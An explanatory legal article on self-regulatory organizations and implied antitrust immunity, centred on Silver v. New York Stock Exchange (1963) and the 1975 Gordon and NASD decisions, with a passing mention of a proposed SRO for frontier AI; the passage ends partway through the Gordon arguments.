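# Self-regulatory organizations and implied antitrust immunity after Silver v. New York Stock Exchange

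## Antitrust law, self-regulation and the Exchange Act of 1934

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body that writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them. The best-known American examples are in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees nearly 4,000 securities firms and about 640,000 brokers, and it levied $95.1 million in fines in 2015, according to *Double Deference in Administrative Law* (Hammond, 2016). The National Futures Association does similar work in derivatives, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation writes reliability rules for the electric grid. A federal agency supervises each of them; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

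Hammond reserves the name SRO for bodies like these, which issue binding rules under an agency's oversight. Other people use it for any industry body that makes and enforces rules, so "supervised SRO" is a clearer term for the kind that an agency oversees. Organizations that only draft technical standards differ from SROs because they cannot punish anyone. When the government turns one of their standards into law, an agency enforces it.

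Antitrust law presumes that rivals should decide separately whom to deal with, but an SRO's heaviest sanction, exclusion, works only if they act together. Congress has sometimes specified which law prevails. Often it has not, and courts must then decide whether a regulatory statute that doesn't mention antitrust still bars an antitrust claim. If they find that it does, the result is called implied immunity. The leading case on SROs is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), and much of the later law also comes from securities disputes. In 2026 companies and officials proposed an SRO for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and it would face the same conflict.

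### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade." A violation is a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $100 million for a corporation, and by a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

Read literally, Section 1 of the Sherman Act would forbid much ordinary commerce, since nearly any contract restrains someone. The U.S. Supreme Court has therefore long read it to cover only unreasonable restraints, as it restated in *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018). A plaintiff must prove that separate businesses made an agreement that unreasonably restrained competition.

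Under the per se rule, proof of the agreement is enough to establish a violation. The rule covers a small group of agreements, of types that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output." These are typically horizontal agreements (those between competitors), and price fixing is the standard example. Courts judge all other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition that hurts consumers. The defendant must then offer a reason why the restraint helps competition. If the defendant does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendant could reasonably have achieved the same benefit by less restrictive means.

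The outcome of an antitrust case depends heavily on which test the court applies. Under the per se rule, the court does not consider the defendants' reasons, so an industry body that expelled a member for endangering the public could not avoid liability by proving the danger.

Private parties, as well as the government, can enforce section 1. Under section 4 of the Clayton Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whom an antitrust violation injures in business or property may sue in federal court for three times the loss, plus costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. Section 16 allows private parties to seek injunctions. These rights are awkward for an SRO because a firm it has just shut out can sue without first persuading a prosecutor to act.

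### How a membership rule becomes a boycott

One company may generally refuse to do business with another. An agreement among competitors to refuse is a group boycott, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns may be illegal, especially if the group has market power. The FTC also counts the lack of a business justification against a boycott. The Supreme Court was less guarded in the mid-twentieth century, when it called group boycotts illegal per se, that is, regardless of their justification. The Court narrowed this per se rule in 1985.

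An enforcement program can fit the definition of a boycott almost exactly, as one did in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). The Guild's 176 dress manufacturers wanted to stop "style piracy," the copying of designs that neither patent nor copyright protected. In 1936 they sold more than 60 percent of American women's garments wholesaling at $10.75 and above, so most shops needed some of their stock. The Guild registered its members' designs, sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, and ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. It sent manufacturers red cards naming uncooperative retailers and white cards naming cooperative ones. It also audited its members' books and fined those who had sold to a red-carded shop, once as much as $1,500. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate,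 more than half of them only because of the threat of losing supplies.

The FTC ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order. The Guild had offered evidence that its program was reasonable and had benefited manufacturers, workers, retailers and consumers. The Justices saw no error in the FTC's refusal to hear much of it. They added that competitors could not combine to suppress design copying even if every state treated it as a legal wrong. Justice Hugo Black's opinion called the combination "in reality an extra-governmental agency," with its own rules and its own courts. That description also fits an SRO, but the Guild did not operate under a regulatory statute.

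Four years later, in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court considered by-laws under which the publishers of more than 1,200 newspapers had agreed not to sell news to nonmembers. The board could fine or suspend a publisher who disobeyed, and the members could expel one at their absolute discretion, with no appeal. An applicant who would compete with an existing member had to win a majority vote if that member objected, and had to make a payment, which was more than $1.4 million for a morning paper in New York. The association argued that property owners may choose their associates. The Court answered that businesses cannot immunize an arrangement for stifling competition by adopting a "membership device."

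Members of bodies like these may never discuss the firm they end up shunning. They agree when they join, by promising to obey whatever the body later decides, and its officials afterward name the firms to be shunned. The Supreme Court held in *Silver* that such a "blanket subscription to possible future restraints" does not excuse the restraints once they occur.

An association's policy can still count as an agreement among its members. In 2018 FIFA, the governing body of world soccer, announced that leagues must play their official season games in their home territory, which ended plans for a Spanish league match in Miami. The promoter sued, and in *Relevent Sports v. U.S. Soccer Federation* (2023) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the policy, together with the leagues' promise on joining to follow FIFA's policies, amounted to an agreement among all the leagues,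 whether or not they had voted for it. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in April 2024, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *Supreme Court's Cert Denial Leaves Low Pleading Bar for Claims Against Sports Leagues* (2024).

*Relevent* settles only whether an agreement exists. The Second Circuit did not decide whether FIFA's policy was unlawful, and it acknowledged that many joint decisions are harmless or necessary. Rivals cannot stage a match, for example, without agreeing how many players may be on the field. The FTC likewise warns only against association rules that seek to override ordinary competition among members, and its staff will give an advisory opinion on a proposed rule that raises doubts. But a body that disciplines people is unlikely to succeed in arguing that its members never agreed. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting in *Silver*, assumed that almost every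 exercise of an exchange's duty to regulate itself would involve an actual or threatened group boycott.

### From private clubs to regulated exchanges

American courts at first left the stock exchanges largely alone. Judges treated an exchange, which had a limited number of members, as a private club with wide latitude to discipline them, as in a New York decision of 1888. The comparison became less convincing as exchanges became central to the economy. By 1962 the New York Stock Exchange alone handled $47.4 billion in transactions, 86 percent of the dollar volume on all registered exchanges. After the abuses of 1929 recurred in the summer of 1933, a House committee concluded that private leaders would not reform the markets without "Government help and protection."

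In the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, Congress kept self-regulation and made it a legal duty. As the Supreme Court explained in *Silver*, an exchange had to register with the SEC and, to do so, submit rules that were "just and adequate to insure fair dealing and to protect investors." The rules also had to provide for the expulsion, suspension or disciplining of members whose conduct was "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade." So from 1934 an exchange could not lawfully give up the power to punish its members, even though punishing them exposed it to liability under section 1 of the Sherman Act.

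The SEC had a reserve power to alter or supplement an exchange's rules on twelve listed subjects, including trading hours and commission rates, and on "similar matters." William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC before he joined the Supreme Court, said the government would "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hope never to use it.

This power covered only the exchanges' rules. If an exchange applied a sound rule to the wrong firm, or applied it to hurt a competitor, the SEC had no authority to review the decision. The SEC also had little control over disciplinary procedure. In 1934 Congress told it to study how exchanges disciplined their members, and the next year it reported with recommendations that it left the exchanges to adopt voluntarily. In 1941 it asked Congress to extend its rulemaking power to rules on disciplining members, but Congress did not act.

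Congress put tighter controls on self-regulation in the rest of the securities business. Many securities did not trade on an exchange, and dealers around the country bought and sold them "over the counter," mostly by wire and telephone. The Maloney Act of 1938, which amended the 1934 Act, allowed associations of these dealers, such as the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's forerunner, to register with the SEC. When such an association disciplined a member, the SEC could review the decision, and a court could then review the SEC's action. The SEC could also suspend or revoke a dealer's membership itself, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing.

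For decades, a dealer whom the NASD disciplined could take the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but a firm that the New York Stock Exchange harmed could not. Congress did not extend this review to the exchanges until 1975. Until then, an antitrust suit was one of the few outside checks on how an exchange applied its rules in a particular case.

### Four kinds of protection

An exchange that expels a broker and is sued by that broker for treble damages under section 1 of the Sherman Act has four possible defenses. They are easy to confuse because each can prevent the broker from recovering anything.

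An express exemption is one that Congress has written into a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *"Clear Incompatibility" Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity* (2007) gives examples, including certain joint rate agreements among railroads and the joint sale of television rights by professional sports leagues. Insurance is exempt to the extent that state law regulates it. The court would not need to look for a conflict between antitrust law and regulation if an express exemption covered the expulsion, but the 1934 Act contains no such exemption.

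Courts infer implied immunity, which no statute states expressly, when an antitrust claim would conflict with a regulatory scheme, for instance by subjecting a business to contradictory commands. The conflict must amount to what courts called "plain repugnancy" in older cases and "clear incompatibility" in newer ones. An agency's jurisdiction over the industry is not enough by itself. Where immunity applies, the antitrust claim of a broker expelled from an exchange fails, even if the expulsion hurt competition.

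A justification, unlike an exemption, leaves antitrust law in force. An expelled broker may sue, and the exchange must show that the expulsion served the purposes of the 1934 Act. A successful defense protects only that expulsion, and would not cover a later one meant to prop up members' commissions. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Silver*, concluding that the 1934 scheme was not pervasive enough to exempt exchanges altogether, but that particular acts of self-regulation within its scope could still be justified.

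SROs also have common-law immunity from damages for their regulatory acts. Hammond notes that courts frequently treat SROs as government actors for this purpose, but usually not when someone asserts a constitutional right against one. This immunity depends on the kind of work the SRO was doing when it caused the harm, while implied antitrust immunity depends on whether the antitrust and securities statutes conflict, so a ruling on one does not decide the other.

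An exchange that claims implied immunity must overcome the presumption that Congress does not repeal one statute by passing another that never mentions it. Courts traditionally say that "repeals by implication are not favored." One reason for the presumption is that Congress knows how to write an exemption when it wants one. The Supreme Court made this point in ruling against the Associated Press, noting that Congress had legislated expressly when it wanted to let cooperatives interfere with competition, as it had for farmers.

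In *Silver* the Supreme Court turned the presumption against implied repeal into a test for exchanges. A court may find that the 1934 Act impliedly repeals the antitrust laws only where the Act could not work otherwise, and only as far as needed to make it work. An exchange's general power to make rules for its members is therefore not enough to give it immunity. The New York Stock Exchange had that power, and the Court still held it liable for a boycott it had imposed without giving the target a hearing.

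## Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963): a boycott without a hearing

That boycott targeted Harold J. Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas. Judge Frederick van Pelt Bryan, the federal trial judge in New York who first decided the case, set out the history. Silver opened Municipal Securities Company in 1955 to trade municipal bonds. By February 1959 it had sixteen employees and four branches elsewhere in Texas, and its 1958 transactions had totaled $54.6 million. In 1958 he formed a second firm, Municipal Securities Company, Inc., to trade corporate securities over the counter. It had seven employees and traded $6.85 million in the seven months before February 1959. Both firms had registered with the SEC and belonged to the NASD, but not to the New York Stock Exchange.

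Over-the-counter dealers found the going price by calling one another, and the fastest way was a private wire, a direct telephone line that a trader opened by flipping a switch. Silver's firms had thirteen of these wires to members of the Exchange. They also had a direct telegraph link to one member's New York office and a ticker that carried prices from the Exchange floor. Member firms paid for most of the wires, and Silver paid $5 or $6 a month for others. Such equipment was common in the trade. One member firm told the Exchange that it had private wires to most of the NASD's members in Dallas.

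The Exchange's rules barred members from keeping wires to nonmembers without its consent, and it could order any wire disconnected at any time. In the summer of 1958 it gave "temporary approval" to the new firm's wires and began its usual investigation of the applicant. On February 12, 1959, without telling Silver, it directed its members to disconnect both firms. By March 2 all of them had done so.

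Silver learned of the order the next morning, when one of the member firms telephoned him. He called the Exchange, and an official told him that it did not give reasons. He went to New York on February 16 and got the same answer. Ten days later he wrote to the Exchange's president, Keith Funston, to ask for temporary reinstatement, an explanation and a chance to answer any charges. Funston replied that he could understand why Silver wanted the reasons, but that Silver could surely understand why the Exchange would not supply them. Member firms and banks wrote to vouch for Silver. Chase Manhattan reported that people considered the firm's principals "men of ability and integrity." The Exchange did not change its position, and in April Silver sued.

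He learned the reasons only through the lawsuit, and he never learned all of them. As Bryan recounted, the Exchange relied on four things. Silver and his wife had sold some shares in 1955, about two months after stating in writing that they had "no present intention" of selling. Silver had left two corporations off a list of his business connections over ten years. In 1953 the Defense Department had suspended the couple's security clearances. The Exchange also had a confidential file, which its lawyer described as "scurrilous." The Exchange would disclose the file only if the judge ordered it to or the Silvers promised not to sue for libel or slander. The lawyer offered to show it to the judge alone, but Bryan refused to read anything that Silver could not answer, and the Exchange never produced the file.

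Bryan found little merit in the other three reasons. The SEC had known about the share sale and acquiesced in it, and the Silvers "could easily have" refuted that charge if anyone had put it to them. Nothing showed that the omissions from the list were deliberate or important. The Exchange knew that the Defense Department had suspended the clearances but did not know why. In June 1959, in *Greene v. McElroy*, the Supreme Court held the clearance program unauthorized because it did not allow people to confront and cross-examine their accusers. The Defense Department then struck the Silvers' case from its records.

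The newer firm soon stopped operating, and Silver died while the case was on appeal. His widow, Evelyn, continued it as executor of his estate.

### No immunity, then full immunity

The Exchange claimed antitrust immunity only for acts that carried out its duties under the 1934 Act, and it said that disconnecting Silver was such an act. In 1961 Bryan rejected the claim. He read the Act as giving an exchange authority over trading in its listed securities and over its members' ethics, but leaving the over-the-counter market to the SEC. An exchange that tried to control its members' dealings in that market therefore risked antitrust liability.

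Bryan also thought the SEC's supervision was too limited to replace antitrust law. The SEC accepted an exchange's rules for filing if they met minimum standards, without approving them. A nonmember harmed by the rules had no procedure for challenging them before the SEC. If the Exchange were right, Silver would have no remedy anywhere "on the mere say-so of a private association." Bryan also pointed out that the Maloney Act had a clause making it prevail over any conflicting law, while Congress had written no such clause for the exchanges.

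After rejecting the immunity defense, Bryan applied the per se rule and ruled for Silver on the wires without a trial. He ordered the Exchange to stop interfering with them and left the amount of damages for later. He added that the Exchange would have lost even under the rule of reason, because it had acted "arbitrarily and unreasonably." He sent the ticker claim to trial because the Exchange supplied that service itself and might have withdrawn it as a single business, not in combination with its members.

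The Second Circuit reversed in 1962 by two votes to one. Judge Hays, writing for the majority, saw no basis in the 1934 Act for distinguishing listed from unlisted securities. The SEC had supported the expulsion or suspension of exchange members for misconduct in over-the-counter trading. As a friend of the court, it asked the judges not to cast doubt on the exchanges' right to discipline members for such conduct, even where a nonmember might suffer indirectly. Hays also presumed that the SEC approved of the Exchange's rules, because it had the power to change them and had not done so.

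Hays then extended the immunity to mistaken and even unreasonable decisions. He argued that an exchange that risked antitrust liability every time it misapplied a rule would be reluctant to discipline anyone, and that the policy of self-regulation would then fail. He borrowed the standard that protects judges from damages suits, under which an exchange would be liable only if it acted in "the clear absence of all jurisdiction." He acknowledged that the Exchange's procedure toward Silver "may well be characterized as arbitrary" and said a court could review it, but under some law other than the Sherman Act. He sent the case back so that the parties could reconsider it on that basis.

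Judge Waterman, in dissent, relied on two Supreme Court decisions about other regulated industries. In *United States v. Borden Co.* (1939), the Court held that the Secretary of Agriculture's unused authority to regulate the marketing of farm products did not suspend the Sherman Act. In *Georgia v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1945), it held that the antitrust ban on rate-fixing agreements still applied to railroads, because Congress had given the federal commission that regulated them no power to lift it. Waterman also doubted that the SEC, which had no special knowledge of antitrust law, could be left to enforce it.

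The Supreme Court reversed the Second Circuit on May 20, 1963, without adopting Bryan's reasoning. It thought Bryan had wrongly treated the wire rules as outside the 1934 Act. It also rejected Hays's assumption that, because the Exchange could lawfully make such rules, antitrust law did not govern how it applied them. Only Justice Tom Clark would have decided the case on Bryan's grounds.

### Reconciling the two statutes

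Justice Arthur Goldberg, writing for the majority, first considered the case as if the 1934 Act did not exist. The Exchange and its members had together deprived two competitors of a service they needed, which would have been a group boycott and illegal per se. The Court held that it did not matter that members would still trade with Silver by other means, because they had jointly withheld something valuable to his business. A dealer without wires got prices late and lost trades that would have come to him if he had been easier to reach.

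The 1934 Act complicated the case because it required the Exchange to police its members, who could not avoid dealing with nonmembers. In fiscal 1961, members handled more than half of the dollar volume of over-the-counter trading, which brought in about a fifth of their gross income. Some of the firms they dealt with in that market were disreputable. An Exchange official described the "boiler shop," a small office that used high-pressure telephone calls to sell people more securities, and often worse ones, than they should buy. A member that dealt with such a firm could lose its own or its customers' money, and could damage public confidence in the Exchange. The Court therefore concluded that the wire rules were relevant to the Exchange's statutory duty. It also accepted that enforcing them would inevitably affect outsiders, often more seriously than members.

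The Court then resolved the conflict between the statutes with its test for implied repeal, which it called the guiding principle for reconciling them. Under that test, the 1934 Act displaces antitrust law only "to the minimum extent necessary" to make the Act work. The Exchange needed the power to regulate wires to carry out its duty, but that did not mean it needed protection from antitrust law for every decision to cut one.

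The Court next relied on the SEC's lack of power to review an exchange's individual decisions. Silver therefore had no agency remedy to pursue before he went to court, and an antitrust judgment could not conflict with an SEC ruling on his wires. The gap also weighed against immunity, because an exchange might use its rules to injure a competitor for no legitimate regulatory reason, and the SEC had no authority to stop it. Goldberg reasoned that some review by an agency or a court was entirely compatible with the Act. He thought antitrust law "peculiarly appropriate" for the task because it protects individual businesses from the combined action of others.

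In footnote 12, the Court said that "a different case would arise" if the SEC and the courts could review the exchanges' decisions, as they could the NASD's, and it expressly left that case undecided. Goldberg repeated the reservation in the main text. He thus gave organizations whose decisions an agency reviews an argument that *Silver* does not control their cases, though he did not promise them immunity. In a special study of the securities markets, the SEC (1963) likewise called the absence of its review "crucial" to the Court's reasoning.

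Goldberg conceded that the decision put exchanges in a difficult position. They had to restrain trade to do what Congress required, but without SEC rulings as a guide, they could not know in advance which restraints an antitrust court would consider excessive. He answered that the rule of reason is flexible enough to give an exchange "breathing space." This is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that the boycott would be illegal per se, unless the 1934 Act changes the test for exchanges. His distinction between exemption and justification implies that it does, though he did not put it quite this way.

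### Why the missing hearing decided the case

The Exchange had a legitimate rule and a possible defense, but it lost because of how it had used the rule. Silver had promptly and repeatedly asked what he was supposed to have done. The Court held that an exchange cannot justify harming a nonmember who protests unless it has some way of telling him its reasons and letting him reply.

Goldberg first reasoned that secrecy served no policy of the 1934 Act. Congress wanted exchanges to protect investors and promote fair dealing, and an exchange that used its great economic power without explanation would undermine public confidence. A hearing would also make abuse less likely, because officials who must state their grounds will hesitate to make accusations they cannot support, and the accused may be able to rebut one-sided information. Finally, a hearing would produce a record for a later antitrust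 court, which could hardly review the decision if the exchange were free to obscure what had happened.

The Exchange objected that if it disclosed its reasons and sources, it and its informants might face defamation suits. Goldberg answered that defamation law already gave such communications a qualified privilege, and that the Exchange could reduce the risk further by admitting only the parties and necessary witnesses to the hearing. He also rejected the fear that everyone the Exchange had ever disciplined without a hearing could now sue, because the doctrines of waiver and delay would presumably defeat claims by people who had failed to protest at the time. He added that hearings would not be a heavy burden, because the Exchange's constitution already guaranteed one to any member accused of breaking its rules.

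Goldberg based the hearing requirement on the limits of an exchange's authority under the 1934 Act. "The point is not that the antitrust laws impose the requirement," he wrote. On his reasoning, the Sherman Act forbids the boycott and only the 1934 Act can excuse it. Congress designed the 1934 Act to secure fair dealing, so it cannot have meant to protect self-regulation "carried out in a fundamentally unfair manner." An exchange that refuses a hearing exceeds its authority under the 1934 Act and so does not reach what the Court called the "threshold of justification." Its boycott therefore violates the Sherman Act.

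On this view, fair procedure matters because the exchange is relying on a regulatory statute. A group of competitors with no such statute has no excuse that a hearing could preserve. The dress manufacturers in *Fashion Originators' Guild* had trial and appeal tribunals and still lost. By the same logic, the Supreme Court declined in 1985 to treat the lack of a hearing as decisive against a private body with no regulatory mandate.

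In the main text of his opinion, Goldberg rejected the view that any association must hold a hearing or violate the Sherman Act. His footnotes are less careful. In footnote 16 he referred to safeguards that the antitrust laws "make imperative in cases like this," and in footnote 17 to rights "required under the antitrust laws." Read alone, the notes might suggest the rule he rejected, but the main text is the better guide because it addresses the question directly.

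Because the missing hearing was enough for liability, the Court did not ask whether the Exchange's belated reasons were sound. Goldberg defended this in footnote 18. He cited many state decisions that had made unions and other private associations pay damages for denying fair procedure, without asking whether they had good grounds for their actions. He also thought a judge could not reliably determine afterward how a hearing would have ended, so requiring Silver to prove that he would have won could deny him compensation he deserved.

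### Justice Stewart's dissent

Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice John Marshall Harlan, agreed that the boycott would ordinarily be illegal, that the Exchange had acted within the area the 1934 Act assigned to it, and that an exchange could misuse its rules to harm competition. He objected to the last five pages of the majority's analysis, where, he wrote, the problem "seems suddenly to change" from antitrust into due process.

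He said that exchanges should perhaps always hold hearings, but that no one had briefed or argued the point. He added that public confidence in the markets was fragile and that an exchange might sometimes need to take preliminary action at once. He would have left the choice to Congress and the SEC, which in his view had not neglected it. The SEC had reported in 1935 that the New York Stock Exchange and many others had voluntarily adopted its recommendations on discipline. In 1938 it had informally secured an overhaul of the Exchange's constitution. Exchange representatives had recently told Congress that they informally reported all their disciplinary actions to the SEC. The SEC thus exercised more oversight than the majority suggested, though none of it let Silver appeal.

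In his best-known argument, Stewart imagined an exchange cutting off the operator of a "bucket shop," a fraudulent brokerage, without notice or a hearing. As he read the majority opinion, the operator would collect treble damages in a lawsuit even if the exchange could prove the fraud "to an absolute certainty." He thought this would frustrate the 1934 Act and do nothing for the antitrust laws. Even if Congress had wanted exchanges to hold hearings, he could not believe that it would have enforced the duty through private antitrust suits for treble damages.

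Stewart also thought the majority had misunderstood what makes conduct violate the antitrust laws. In the dress manufacturers' case, the Supreme Court had said that reasonable methods did not make an unlawful combination lawful. By the same logic, he argued, liability did not depend on whether the defendants had acted arbitrarily. He believed the majority was using the Sherman Act to enforce its own idea of fair procedure under "a totally unrelated statute." He compared this to *Duplex Printing Press Co. v. Deering* (1921), in which the Court had applied the antitrust laws to a labor union's boycott, and he thought the aftermath of that decision was a sufficient warning.

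Instead of requiring a hearing, Stewart proposed a good-faith test. The 1934 Act would remove antitrust liability for anything an exchange did in good faith to carry out its statutory duty. An exchange would still be liable if it conspired with outsiders or tried to use its power to monopolize, and members would be liable if they conspired to use the exchange's machinery to suppress competition. The immunity under his test was narrower than the one Hays had granted, which covered unreasonable decisions without any inquiry into motive. Stewart would have set aside the Second Circuit's judgment and sent the case back to Bryan's court to apply the good-faith test.

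In the majority's view, the boycott itself violated the Sherman Act, and the lack of a hearing mattered only to whether the 1934 Act excused it. That is a good answer to the charge that the Court was using the Sherman Act to punish unfair procedure. The dress manufacturers in *Fashion Originators' Guild* had no comparable statute to invoke, so the Court did not have to decide whether their methods fell within one.

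Goldberg replied to the argument about speed by noting that the Exchange gave its members hearings, even though an exchange must act just as promptly against a dishonest member. The Exchange could hold a hearing quickly enough to protect investors. If the conduct also broke the federal securities laws, the SEC could ask a court for an injunction in the meantime.

Goldberg's answer to the problem of the swindler was less complete. He could say that an exchange can avoid liability by explaining itself when asked, and that a court should not guess the result of a hearing the exchange refused to hold. Both points are persuasive in a case like Silver's, where the evidence was doubtful and the accused had plausible replies, but less so where the fraud is beyond dispute. Silver still had to prove his damages, and the Court did not say whether an exchange could use evidence of fraud to reduce them.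 But it did not deny that an exchange would be liable even where the fraud was clear.

One weakness of Stewart's good-faith test is that it can protect an exchange that honestly relies on bad information. If the officials who read the confidential file believed it, the test would probably have protected them, even though Silver never learned what the file contained and the judge never saw it. The test also requires a court to judge motives, which is difficult when the defendant will not disclose its reasons.

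Reardon (1964), in *Antitrust—Clayton Act—Stock Exchange Held Liable under Antitrust Laws*, shared Stewart's concern about the remedy. He accepted that the decision placed a duty of fair procedure on exchanges, but argued that antitrust law's "severe treble damage sanctions" were the wrong way to enforce it. He preferred an injunction, ordinary damages for breach of the duty, or the two tort claims in Silver's original complaint, which accused the Exchange of inducing its members to break their contracts with him and of intentionally harming him without reasonable cause. These remedies would have left the swindler with less to gain, but they would also have given an exchange less reason to hold a hearing.

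The Second Circuit later reduced the swindler problem in *Cowen v. New York Stock Exchange* (1967), another opinion by Judge Hays. Max Cowen, who worked for a member firm, bought bonds from three sisters at less than the market price, knowing that someone had endorsed the bonds in the name of the sisters' father after he died. When the firm questioned him, he admitted the transaction and gave up his $500 profit, and the firm dismissed him. He sued, alleging that the Exchange had ordered the dismissal without giving him a hearing. The court held that he did not need one because he had known the precise charges and admitted them. It also found that his dismissal served the purposes of the 1934 Act. After *Cowen*, a wrongdoer who has confessed cannot collect damages merely because the exchange did not hold a hearing. Stewart's concern still applies to a swindler who denies the charges and is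 refused a hearing.

### The questions the Court left open

Because Silver won on procedure, the Supreme Court did not say how a court should judge a decision that an exchange reaches after a fair hearing. Goldberg listed the possibilities as "a standard of arbitrariness, good faith, reasonableness, or some other measure" and put off the choice until a case required it. Until then, even an exchange that followed *Silver* exactly could not know which standard its decision would have to meet. Under a good-faith standard, an exchange could make an honest mistake and still win, while a court applying a reasonableness standard might hold it liable for a sincere decision that went further than investor protection required.

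Nerenberg (1964), an SEC staff attorney writing in a personal capacity, said in *Applicability of the Antitrust Laws to the Securities Field* that the Court had "finessed" the broader question of how antitrust law applies to the securities business. The criticism is partly fair. The Court rejected a total exemption and gave lower courts a principle for deciding how much immunity to imply, but it did not apply that principle to a substantive dispute, such as whether a rule was stricter than necessary or whether an exchange had expelled a firm to protect its members' business.

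The Court also left the form of the hearing largely undefined. An exchange had to disclose the charge and allow an answer, but Goldberg did not say who should preside, how much of its evidence the exchange must reveal, or whether the accused could question witnesses. He wrote of a hearing "if timely requested," so an exchange seems to owe a hearing only when the person affected asks for one.

The largest open question for the future of self-regulation, raised in footnote 12, was whether an agency's power to review individual decisions would displace antitrust law. The SEC study argued that the SEC, not the antitrust courts, should have primary jurisdiction over how exchanges used their power. In 1975, Congress extended SEC review to the exchanges, which removed the gap in oversight that Goldberg had relied on.

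## Gordon and NASD (1975): immunity for conduct the SEC supervises

The Supreme Court addressed the question from footnote 12 in two decisions on June 26, 1975, three weeks after Congress extended the SEC's review to the exchanges. Both concerned practices that the SEC had long had some power to control. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange*, all nine Justices held that antitrust law did not reach the fixed commissions that exchange members charged the public. In *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers*, five of the nine gave mutual funds, securities firms and the NASD antitrust immunity for restrictions on the resale of fund shares.

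### Fixed commissions from 1792

Brokers in New York had agreed on minimum commissions since 1792, when the founders of the New York Stock Exchange promised one another to charge at least a quarter of one percent. In 1913 a House committee reported that the Exchange suspended members for one to five years for a first violation of the minimum and expelled them for a second, and that the rule's object was "to prevent competition amongst the members." The committee still thought most of the rates reasonable and did not propose to end the practice.

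An agreement among competing sellers to fix commissions would ordinarily be illegal per se. But Howard Shapiro, who argued *Gordon* for the Justice Department before the Supreme Court, said that until 1963 everyone, including the department's own antitrust lawyers, had assumed fixed commissions were a normal and necessary feature of the exchanges.

Shareholders of five mutual funds brought an early challenge, which the Supreme Court declined to hear in 1967. Chief Justice Earl Warren dissented, noting that the public was paying more than $1.2 billion a year at the uniform minimum rate, and that the commission on an order for 10,000 shares was a hundred times the commission on 100 shares. The Seventh Circuit had found antitrust immunity in a two-page opinion. Warren called this a "blunderbuss approach" that fell far short of the close analysis *Silver* required.

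Richard Gordon sued the New York and American Stock Exchanges and two member firms, Merrill Lynch and Bache, in early 1971 on behalf of small investors. Customers were about to gain the right to negotiate commissions on the part of an order above $500,000, but they still had to pay the fixed rate on anything smaller. Gordon sought $1.5 billion in treble damages. The trial court and the Second Circuit both ruled for the exchanges.

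### The SEC's power over commissions

Section 19(b) of the 1934 Act listed twelve subjects on which the SEC could change an exchange's rules. The ninth, section 19(b)(9), was "the fixing of reasonable rates of commission." The SEC first had to ask the exchange in writing to make a change. If the exchange refused, the SEC could impose the change after a hearing if it found the change necessary or appropriate to protect investors or to ensure fair dealing or fair administration of the exchange.

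An earlier draft of the bill had referred to "uniform" rates. Samuel Untermyer, chief counsel to the 1913 committee, told the Senate that an exchange could "charge all that the traffic will bear." He urged it to strike "uniform" so that the new agency could set the rates itself, and Congress substituted "reasonable." Gordon's lawyer, Walton Bader, argued from the same change that Congress wanted the market to set commissions and meant the SEC to step in only if they became excessive. The Court sided with Untermyer's reading. It also noted that Congress had written section 19(b)(9) seven years after *United States v. Trenton Potteries Co.* (1927), in which the Court had held price fixing illegal per se.

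The SEC made little use of this power for two decades. A study it announced in 1958 led the New York Stock Exchange to lower some rates and promise more notice of future changes. In its 1963 special study, the SEC found that brokers were getting around the fixed rates by offering large customers special services and "give-ups," in which a broker passed part of its commission to someone else. In 1968 the SEC began to press for specific changes, and the exchanges agreed to a discount on orders over 1,000 shares. The $500,000 threshold for negotiated commissions followed in 1971, and in April 1972 the SEC made the exchanges lower it to $300,000.

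Brokers' profits fell sharply in those years, and the SEC sometimes let them charge more, allowing a service charge on smaller orders in 1970 and a further increase in September 1973. But when it approved the 1973 increase, it announced that it would end fixed commissions after April 30, 1975, if the exchanges had not. The New York Stock Exchange and others refused. In January 1975 the SEC adopted Rule 19b-3, which barred exchanges from fixing the commissions the public paid, starting May 1, 1975, and gave them another year to end the fixed commissions that members charged one another. The SEC had concluded that the fixed system was rigid, encouraged evasion and conflicts of interest, and fragmented the market.

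On June 4, 1975, the ban became part of the 1934 Act. Congress left the SEC some discretion to bring fixed commissions back, but after November 1, 1976, the SEC would have to find that the rates were reasonable in relation to the cost of the service and placed no unnecessary burden on competition. By the time the Court ruled, the practice Gordon had attacked was over, but his claim for damages for past years remained.

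### The Justice Department against the SEC

As friends of the court, the Justice Department supported Gordon and the SEC supported the exchanges. The two agencies agreed that the SEC could control commissions but disagreed on whether that power barred antitrust suits over them.

Shapiro argued that immunity should depend on what the SEC had actually done. If the SEC ordered the exchanges to fix commissions, they could not obey both the order and the Sherman Act, so the Sherman Act would have to give way. If it merely asked for a rule and explained why, a court should give its reasons some weight but still decide whether the rule was necessary to make the 1934 Act work. The SEC's mere tolerance of a rule should give an exchange no immunity. Gordon would therefore be entitled to a trial. Shapiro thought the risk of such trials would be good for exchanges because it would lead them to examine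 their own rules more carefully and leave less for the SEC to correct.

William Jackson, representing the exchanges, disagreed and told the Justices that the SEC's power was enough to displace antitrust law whether or not the agency used it. He said it would be unfair to make an exchange pay treble damages for something that a government agency could have stopped but did not. He added that Shapiro's approach would force an exchange into "a charade, a sham," in which it refused a request it was happy to grant just to provoke a hearing and a formal order.

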